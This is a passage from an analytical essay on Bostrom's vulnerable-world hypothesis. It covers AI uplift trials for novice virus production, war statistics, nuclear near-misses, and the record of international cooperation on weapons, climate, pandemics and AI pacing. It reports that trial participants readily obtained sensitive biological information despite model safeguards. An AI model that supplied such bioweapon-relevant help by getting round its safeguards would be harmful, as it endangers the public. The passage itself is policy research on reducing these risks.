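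A novel can make this psychology believable, but it isn't evidence of how common it is. Even in the book, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who reached his views through radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in a democracy. These cases are compatible with Ćirković's claim that totalitarianism accounts for a "significant fraction" of the residual, but he doesn't estimate the fraction.

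The vicious circle matters less if Bostrom is right about numbers, since by his reasoning doubling or halving the residual would change the risk only slightly. If the residual is small, repression that adds to it could do real harm, but deradicalization would also be more useful. More surveillance could still reduce the risk overall if it stops more plots than it creates. If it stopped nine plots in ten, it would help unless repression increased the number of plots at least tenfold.

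### Is AI increasing the number who could act?

Much of the recent research on AI and biological weapons concerns *N*, particularly whether AI models can make up for a lack of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a real laboratory. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

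One study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks without instruction on tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. The developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, were switched off for the study.

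Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, so the AI models made no detectable difference to the main result. They did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the internet group, and 69 per cent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

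That range includes both no benefit and a large one. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and chose the trial's size on that basis. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result doesn't rule out that AI helps novices, although a very large benefit from those models now looks unlikely.

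Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because practical skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices may not have noticed. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

The trial doesn't show how many people could make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. They also did not study how a weapon might spread, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Still, about one in fifteen untrained participants completed the core tasks with only the internet.

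The trial also used models from mid-2025. One of the people who ran it notes in a post published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, that developers released four new leading models during the trial. He still thinks the result should make people somewhat less worried, since it surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year, but nobody seems to have published one using 2026 models.

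AI helps novices much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. AI can therefore supply knowledge, but a novice who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to grow one.

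The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. But it reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live human virus, and that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert on several relevant design tasks. Automating laboratories would narrow the gap between planning and doing, and AI systems have already planned and carried out some physical experiments.

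Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist has less left to learn, so if AI does enable people to cause a catastrophe, it will probably enable experts first. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with experts that tested only planning. Biologists with doctorates planned better with AI than with the internet alone, but assessors judged none of their plans fully workable. The METR post argues that trials with teams of experts are essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

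For this group, Sotos's count of 180,000 experienced authors is a more useful guide to *N* than the number of people with access to a chatbot. If all of them gained the ability to devastate civilization and each had a one in a million chance per year of using it, the risk that at least one of them uses it would be about 16 per cent a year. At one in ten million, it would be about 2 per cent.

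## What the record of war shows

Governments already have weapons that could devastate civilization. Premise 2 holds that they will not coordinate in time to prevent such devastation, and its supporters usually cite war first. Bostrom describes history as "covered head to foot with the pockmarks of war". Optimists can answer that the worst wars are behind us, and people who distrust guardians can answer that governments have also killed enormous numbers of their own subjects.

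### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that every kind of violence, from homicide to war, has been declining for a long time. For war, he relies partly on the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the decades without a world war since 1945. He also measures deaths as a share of the world's population, which makes old wars look much worse. The general An Lushan's rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people, about 5 per cent of humanity at the time, compared with about 3 per cent for the Second World War.

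This comparison has problems. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, warn that the estimated death toll of the rebellion could be ten times too high. Historians long inferred it from tax censuses, which may have counted fewer people partly because the rebellion left fewer tax collectors to count them. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects to dividing war deaths by world population when the question is whether war itself has changed, because this in effect assumes that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. World population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it almost always produces a decline.

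Clauset tested the long peace using the number of soldiers killed in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The sizes of the wars roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much less rare than people would expect. If Americans' heights followed a similar law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare.

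Aaron Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which put it in the top quarter of the wars he studied. States started ten large wars between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the year in which each war began and drawing its size at random from the sizes of the real wars, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimates that the pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before anyone could be confident that it wasn't luck.

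The model also gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The test for a change after 1945 is weak, however, because the data include so few large wars. Clauset accepts that there may have been a change, though not a dramatic one. His result is a reason not to rely on the long peace, but it would look much the same for decades even if Pinker were right.

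The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). According to Reiter's review, *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), the book's central finding is that the global frequency of interstate war has neither risen nor fallen since 1816, apart from local improvements such as the peace in Western Europe. Reiter adds that the standard data omit several wars after 1945, including one between France and Tunisia in 1961. However, a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) reports that, excluding the world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

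Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. On average, 93 years passed between the starts of conflicts that killed at least five million, and the gaps varied widely. Sixty or seventy years without one is therefore weak evidence that such conflicts have become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb also argue that the average toll of past wars understates the danger, because when a few events account for most of the deaths, the record so far will usually not include the largest events that could happen. Correcting for this, they estimate that the true average toll is at least one and a half times the observed one.

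Some statisticians do find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that date a possible shift in the size of wars to around 1950 or 1965, although one of them also suggested the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) found support for the long peace with a new algorithm, but the researchers had set it in advance to consider 1914 and 1939 as turning points. *Forecasting* (2020) compares the idea of the long peace to the Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. It quotes the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who claimed less than sixty years before the First World War that wars were becoming rarer, citing Britain's nearly forty years of peace before its latest war.

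Reiter was more hopeful than Braumoeller. He pointed out in 2020 that, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states, a gap that had not occurred since before Napoleon. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

States fought in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's conflict data programme (*UCDP*, 2026). Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen caused at least 1,000 battle deaths during the year, the most since 1992. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data but puts the total at more than 255,000.

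These figures are bad news, but three years are even weaker evidence of a trend than seventy. The toll for 2025 is also far below the scale of Bostrom's hypothesis, whose threshold of 15 per cent of humanity is about 5,000 times higher. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the only conflict to pass that threshold was China's Three Kingdoms war in the third century, and its toll is highly uncertain. The record supports premise 2 by showing that states still fight and that nobody can rule out another world war, but only modern weapons make it plausible that such a war would devastate civilization.

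### How close did the Cold War come?

Since no nuclear war between states has happened, researchers study incidents that could have led to one. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60, ranging from international crises to technical faults. In 1960, for example, an American warning system detected the rising moon and reported with 99.9 per cent certainty that Soviet missiles were on their way.

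It's hard to know how much each incident should count. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, said that in one bomber accident only the failure of two wires to cross had prevented a nuclear explosion. But an accidental explosion at home isn't a war, and a false alarm that officers recognize in time may be evidence that the safeguards work. Hellman, a cryptographer who applies engineers' methods of risk assessment to nuclear deterrence, notes that it is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous, but he thinks rough estimates are still useful. We can live with a risk of one in 100 million a year, but if the risk is 1 per cent a year, someone who lives to eighty has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war.

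In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimated the risk of nuclear war over the first 66 years of the nuclear age. He considered three routes to war: a crisis that leads directly to it, an accident or false alarm, and a conventional war that escalates. Using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, he put the chance of nuclear war over the whole period above 50 per cent, or slightly more than 1 per cent a year.

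President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one in three is right, all the other dangers together need only have carried a 25 per cent chance of nuclear war to bring the total to 50 per cent. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who had access to much the same information, put the risk at one in 100.

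Bostrom also notes that some prominent scholars think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, because nothing they could win would be worth losing their cities. John Mueller, also a political scientist, thinks that developed countries had already lost their appetite for major war. Both would expect no nuclear war to have occurred, but Lundgren's estimate also gives that outcome a little less than an even chance, so the absence of one does not settle the matter.

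### What survivors can infer

One argument against a high risk of nuclear war is that the war would already have happened. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a wiki page that collects published estimates, rejects a constant risk of 7 per cent a year, the top of one published range, because at that rate the chance of a nuclear war by now would be 99 per cent.

The first of two difficulties with reading the odds this way is that one period of survival is compatible with very different risks. If a thousand planets each went through 66 years of nuclear rivalry with a 1 per cent risk of war a year, about 515 would avoid war. If the risk were a tenth as high, about 936 would. Surviving 66 years therefore less than doubles the odds of the lower risk relative to the higher one.

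The other difficulty is observation selection. Only survivors can examine the record, so nobody would be left to count a war that killed everyone. How much this matters depends on how many people a war would kill. Suppose the chance of avoiding war is *s*, and a fraction *f* of humanity would survive if war occurred. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from everyone who might be looking back, the chance that we see no war in our past is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

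| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of avoiding war for 66 years | Chance of seeing no war in our past, if war kills half of humanity | The same, if war kills 999 people in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 52% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 7% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 89% |

If a war would have killed half of humanity, the fact that none has happened is still strong evidence against a risk of 7 per cent a year, because many people would have survived to remember it, but if it would have killed almost everyone, that fact is almost no evidence. This reasoning assumes that we should treat ourselves as randomly chosen observers, which philosophers dispute. Someone who rejects the assumption may treat the absence of such a war as stronger evidence that the risk is low.

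Observation selection matters little for wars near Bostrom's threshold, where the main problem is the short record. Our survival so far is much weaker reassurance about inventions that would kill everybody.

### States that kill their own subjects

Governments did some of the worst killing of the last century to people already under their control, whereas the case for a guardian is based on the danger of rivalry between governments. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, around four times as many as died in battle. He later raised his total for the century to about 262 million, partly because he came to regard China's famine of 1958 to 1962 as deliberate.

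Historians have good reasons to distrust these totals. Rummel combined published estimates of very uneven quality, so a wild guess could pull his average up. His figure of about 62 million for the Soviet Union is several times what most historians who have worked in the archives accept. Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia and found them much too high. Scholars also disagree about when a famine counts as killing. Even a sceptical count would run to tens of millions.

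Rivalry and repression also overlap. The Nazi government murdered most of its victims during the Second World War, in countries it had conquered. And a weak state can be as deadly as a strong one. Uppsala University recorded about 76,500 deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians in 2025, the most since 1994, mainly because a paramilitary force massacred people after capturing the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

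Cambodia is the most relevant case for Bostrom's threshold. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge government executed, starved or worked to death roughly a fifth of the country's people. A world government that killed the same share of its people would cause civilizational devastation by his definition, without any new weapon.

### Would one authority be safer?

Ending the division into states would by definition end interstate war, but people could still fight over who controlled the single authority. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of 20,858. These averages imply totals of about 3.5 million battle deaths in interstate wars and 4 million in civil wars.

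Their main finding is more favourable to unification. They compared battle deaths from one year to the next within each war, and found that wars become very large mainly by escalating. Each additional year of war brings about a 10 per cent risk that the fighting becomes roughly twice as intense or more, and about a 1 per cent risk that it becomes ten times as intense. Large civil wars tend to calm down, whereas large interstate wars are as likely to escalate further as to shrink. A world authority that turned every interstate war into a civil war might therefore prevent the worst wars.

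But the likely reasons for this difference may not apply to a world state. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a civil war is limited by the population of a single country, and that rebels can't tax and conscript as governments do. A civil war in a world state could involve everyone, and a rebel province might recently have been a country with its own tax offices and army. Clauset and colleagues expect civil wars to have more potential to escalate when the rebels act like a state, as in China and the United States. By Cirillo and Taleb's uncertain estimates, two wars within China each killed a larger share of humanity than the Second World War. These were the Three Kingdoms war, fought as the Han empire fell apart, and the An Lushan rebellion against the Tang dynasty.

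Nuclear weapons would make such a struggle more dangerous. Bostrom mentions in a note that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. If a world authority kept an arsenal to deter rebellion, which Bostrom suggests as one option, control of that arsenal would become the prize in any coup.

The best evidence for a single global authority is the peace within countries. Pinker attributes much of the fall in homicide to governments that took over the use of force from feuding families and lords. A global authority could plausibly reduce war between states in the same way. But Western Europe shows that old enemies can stop fighting without a common ruler. Reiter credits democracy, trade and international organizations with much of the peace between states, although American military protection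 also helped in Europe.

Braumoeller found that an international order can reduce conflict among its members while conflict between members and outsiders may increase. A truly global authority would avoid this problem because it would have no outsiders. While it was still expanding, though, it would have many, some of them with nuclear weapons.

Dividing the world among many governments also limits the damage that any one of them can do to its subjects. Suppose, for illustration, that every government has a 1 per cent chance per century of killing a fifth of its people. Among 200 states of equal size, about two would do so each century, killing 0.2 per cent of humanity. Under one government the average toll is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance that 1.6 billion people die.

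On these numbers, a guardian that reliably prevented world wars would still save lives on average, since another war like the Second World War could kill 3 per cent of humanity and has a 43 per cent chance of happening per century in Clauset's model. The comparison depends on the invented 1 per cent, and on the killing being no worse under a world government than under a national one. Foreign armies ended the mass killing by Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, but there would be no foreign army to stop a world government.

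## What the record of international cooperation shows

Rival states have solved some serious problems together. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped eradicate smallpox while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. So the record of war is not enough to judge premise 2. We also need to know how often states fail to cooperate when all of them would gain from it.

### Why shared interests are not enough

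A collective action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each does better by leaving the work to others. Suppose 200 countries can each spend $1 billion on cutting pollution, and every billion spent brings each country, including the one that spends it, $350 million in benefits. If all pay, each gets $70 billion in benefits. But whatever the others do, a country loses $650 million on its own contribution, so a government that thinks only of its own country won't pay.

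A government can tax everyone in its country, but nobody can tax states, and any state can refuse to join a treaty or leave it. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett modelled how many countries a treaty could hold under those conditions. In a simple version of his model, the members do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would pay, because each billion dollars they spend brings the three of them $1.05 billion. If one left, the other two would stop paying, and the country that left would be worse off. A fourth member could leave without losing out, because the other three would keep paying. The treaty therefore stays at three countries, and the world gets about 1.5 per cent of the possible gain.

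If each billion dollars a country paid brought every country only $11 million, 91 countries would join. But even if all 200 paid, each would come out only $1.2 billion ahead. Barrett concluded that a treaty of this kind can have many members or large potential gains, but not both.

The model weakens the case for relying on treaties to contain black balls, but it assumes that treaty members cannot reward or punish outsiders and that costs stay fixed. Negotiators can sometimes change both conditions. Their success has also depended on how many states had to act and whether anyone could verify that they did.

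| Problem | Who had to act | Cost of complying | Ease of checking | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Every country with the disease | Low, with foreign help | Easy | Eradicated |
| Ozone layer | A few producers, then everyone | Low once substitutes existed | Fairly easy | Production almost ended |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | A few dozen capable states | High for threatened states | Moderate | Nine nuclear states |
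| Biological weapons | Any state with good laboratories | Low for most | Very hard | Large-scale Soviet cheating |
| Climate change | Nearly every state | High, but falling | Fairly easy | Emissions well above 1990 |
| US and Russian warheads | Two states | Low | Good, with inspections | Treaty lapsed in 2026 |
| Sharing of pathogens and vaccines | Nearly every state | Disputed | Mixed | Agreement unfinished |

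### Smallpox, ozone and the bomb

Smallpox was killing about two million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967. Ten years later a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch it naturally. The disease was unusually easy to fight because it had no animal host, its rash was recognizable, and a cheap vaccine gave lasting protection. Every country also gained directly from getting rid of it, and rich countries could stop paying to vaccinate their own people.

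Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) treats eradication as a "weakest link" problem, because the result depends on the country that does least. Somalia was at war with Ethiopia when the last natural case of smallpox occurred there, and one surviving outbreak could have undone the campaign. Policing a cheap weapon of mass destruction would be a similar problem, since every state would have to succeed, but the police would be looking for people trying to hide.

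The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Its negotiators changed the incentives that Barrett's model describes. Members agreed to stop trading in these chemicals with outsiders, so the more countries joined, the more trade a country lost by staying out. Rich members later paid poor ones to switch. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and production of the main chemicals has almost ended. There has still been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

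Conditions also favored agreement on the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. American officials calculated that cuts would benefit the United States far more than they cost, even if no other country joined. Still, governments signed before scientists had established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so states can act on a forecast, though it took them thirteen years from the first scientific warning.

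Nuclear weapons are a harder test of cooperation. In 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. But Kennedy was expressing a fear rather than making a forecast, so the difference between 25 and nine doesn't measure what diplomacy achieved.

The main treaty on nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. Inspectors can check much of this because plants that make bomb material are large and expensive. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until it lost a war in 1991. North Korea joined the treaty, left and then tested a bomb. India,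 Pakistan and Israel never joined. South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

Much of the success of non-proliferation also depended on American power. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, which might otherwise have wanted nuclear weapons, and it pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their weapons programmes. Supporters of a guardian can fairly object that this was not cooperation among equals, but it did not require a world government or an authority that watched every citizen. Non-proliferation is the best evidence against a strong version of premise 2, because it concerns vital security interests, where Bostrom expects cooperation to be least reliable.

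### Biological weapons, the climate and lapsed limits

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

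Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected to the United States, said it had produced smallpox virus by the tonne. If he was right, the Soviet Union, which supplied much of the vaccine for the eradication campaign, was also turning the disease into a weapon.

Biological weapons are hard to police because vaccine makers and weapon makers use much of the same equipment. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing defence and commercial secrets. Biological weapons control is the closest real case to Bostrom's bio-doom, and the treaty failed at policing, the task that would matter most in that scenario. The Soviet government secretly built biological weapons despite the treaty but never used them in a war, so the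 failure did not lead to devastation. With a more contagious agent, however, another accident like the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk might have been enough to cause it.

Cooperation on climate change fits Barrett's model more closely. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for rich countries, and Canada withdrew from it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has since left twice.

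The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century. That would do great harm, but it is far less than the 15 or 20 degrees in Bostrom's "worse global warming". Much of the progress on emissions has come from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which make cutting emissions worthwhile for a country acting alone. Better technology can therefore make up for a weak treaty, but only if the harm builds up slowly enough for the technology to develop.

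New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. In principle it should have been easy to keep, because only the United States and Russia had to comply and they could inspect each other. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that its expiry left the two countries without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades, apart from a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia says it offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year and got no answer.

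Part of the difficulty is disagreement over which states the next nuclear arms treaty should include. The United States wants China included. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China therefore has little reason to accept limits. Russia wants to count the British and French arsenals. A treaty between two states can stop working when a third grows stronger, and each state that joins may want another included.

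The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on nuclear risks without setting a date. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply. The longer record is better. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 at the Cold War peak to about 12,000 now, and the superpowers agreed to many of those cuts while they still distrusted each other.

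Governments also struggled to prepare for another pandemic, only a few years after COVID-19 killed millions of people. WHO members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left out its hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. They missed their deadline of May 2026, and another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

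The negotiators mostly disagree about who gives what to whom. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that African governments want companies to sign contracts before they get access to samples and genetic data. Indonesia, speaking for a wider group, said countries did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. In September the negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Delegates described the talks as calm and saw no reason to rush. They may be right about the text, but a new virus could arrive before they finish. The United States has left the WHO.

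### Commons that nobody rules

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains by adding another animal while all share the damage. He saw private property or coercion as the solution. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how herders, fishers and farmers had actually managed shared resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described groups that had done so for centuries without a private owner or a central authority.

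The Swiss village of Törbel ruled in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check because neighbours could count the cows. A local official fined offenders and kept half of the money, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements had several features in common. Members knew who belonged and where the resource ended. They had a say in rules that suited local conditions, and they monitored one another or hired monitors who answered to them. Offenders faced small penalties at first and larger ones if they persisted. People could settle disputes with little trouble or expense, and the national government left them free to organize. Larger systems consisted of smaller ones.

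Elinor Ostrom's work on village commons refutes the claim that people can never restrain themselves without a ruler, but it applies only partly to the whole world. Villagers meet every day, share customs and expect their grandchildren to live beside each other. They also live under a state that can stop outsiders from seizing the pasture. In a 1999 *Science* article, Ostrom and four colleagues acknowledged that global commons are harder to manage, partly because there is only one globe to experiment on. Villages that made bad rules could fail without ruining the others, and scholars can study only the villages that survived.

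The Montreal Protocol meets many of Ostrom's conditions, since its members can measure the gases, help countries that fall behind and penalize outsiders. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks the most important condition, monitoring, because nobody checks whether members comply. Barrett and Ostrom both give reasons to think that institutions can be designed to make cooperation worthwhile, but those reasons offer little reassurance about a weapon that a few people can build in secret.

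### Attempts to slow AI down

Current efforts to coordinate on AI test premise 2. Coordination should be easier because only a few companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems. But a company that slows down could lose customers, and a state that does so could lose its military lead. Outsiders can also see a large data centre much more easily than they can find out what its owners are training in it.

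Early diplomacy produced little. About sixty countries signed a declaration at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In July 2026 employees of AI companies wrote a letter raising the question of pacing development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

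American competition law became an obstacle almost at once, because it can treat an agreement among rivals to hold back a product as a conspiracy against customers. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an exemption, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said his company would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, citing the companies' public statements as evidence of an illegal pact.

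On 29 September leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 30 November Amodei published a second essay calling for federal legislation. He wants compulsory risk assessments and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The same day Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

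Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. The delay is evidence that a company will accept a small setback on its own, but Amodei himself argues that only a law can make everyone comply. In Barrett's terms, he is asking for a tax collector. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that large companies could afford such rules and small ones could not, so the proposal would protect Anthropic from competition. The proposal could reduce a real danger and also benefit Anthropic.

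An American law would not bind Chinese companies. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

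Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must be involved in any major military operation. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought guardrails were good, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

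The two governments are therefore talking about accidents while continuing to race. That resembles the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Three months of talks is too short a time to judge the AI effort. But AI developers release new models every few months, so an agreement that took nine years, as the missile limits did, could regulate systems long out of date.

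### Is a good average enough?

Suppose the world faces ten dangers that each require cooperation, and states have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding with each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of succeeding with all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, states would need about a 99 per cent chance of success with each danger. Nothing in the historical record comes near that success rate. This is the best argument for premise 2, and it holds even if Ostrom is right about human beings and most treaties do well.

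Most failures of cooperation so far were not fatal, but the arithmetic assumes that every failure is. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades, and greenhouse gas emissions rose for three, without devastating civilization. If only one failure in five led to devastation, the chance of getting through all ten dangers would be about 82 per cent. States have also had time to correct their failures. They cut their arsenals after decades of building them and tightened the ozone treaty several times, but they would have no second chance against a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it.

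The record is also a biased sample, because it consists mostly of problems that developed slowly and in plain view. Governments have much less experience cooperating on secret weapons that any capable laboratory could make, and the one large test of such cooperation went badly. Success may be more likely than average when the danger is obvious and leaders are frightened, as they were after the Cuban missile crisis, but fear can also make a government race harder. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it and the Soviet Union failed to agree even though both had just seen what the bomb could do.

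This is enough for Bostrom's argument, which requires only that cooperation be unreliable. It doesn't establish premise 2, that states *will not* coordinate in time, because whether they do depends heavily on the danger. A guardian would also have to handle every danger. If it had a 90 per cent chance of handling each of ten dangers, its chance of handling all of them would be 35 per cent too, and no other government would be left to notice its mistakes.

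## Remedies that stop short of a global guardian

Even if states can't be relied on to cooperate, narrower measures might still keep people safe. Premise 3 is that such measures cannot give general protection. Bostrom argues for this by describing, for each alternative, a black ball it would not stop. His reasons are mostly sound, but a measure that fails against one danger can work against another, and governments can use several at once.

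### Giving up or delaying technologies

Because Bostrom uses "technology" so broadly, giving it up would mean ending nearly all inventive work everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Giving up particular lines of research is more promising. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because enrichment that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier to build a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that.

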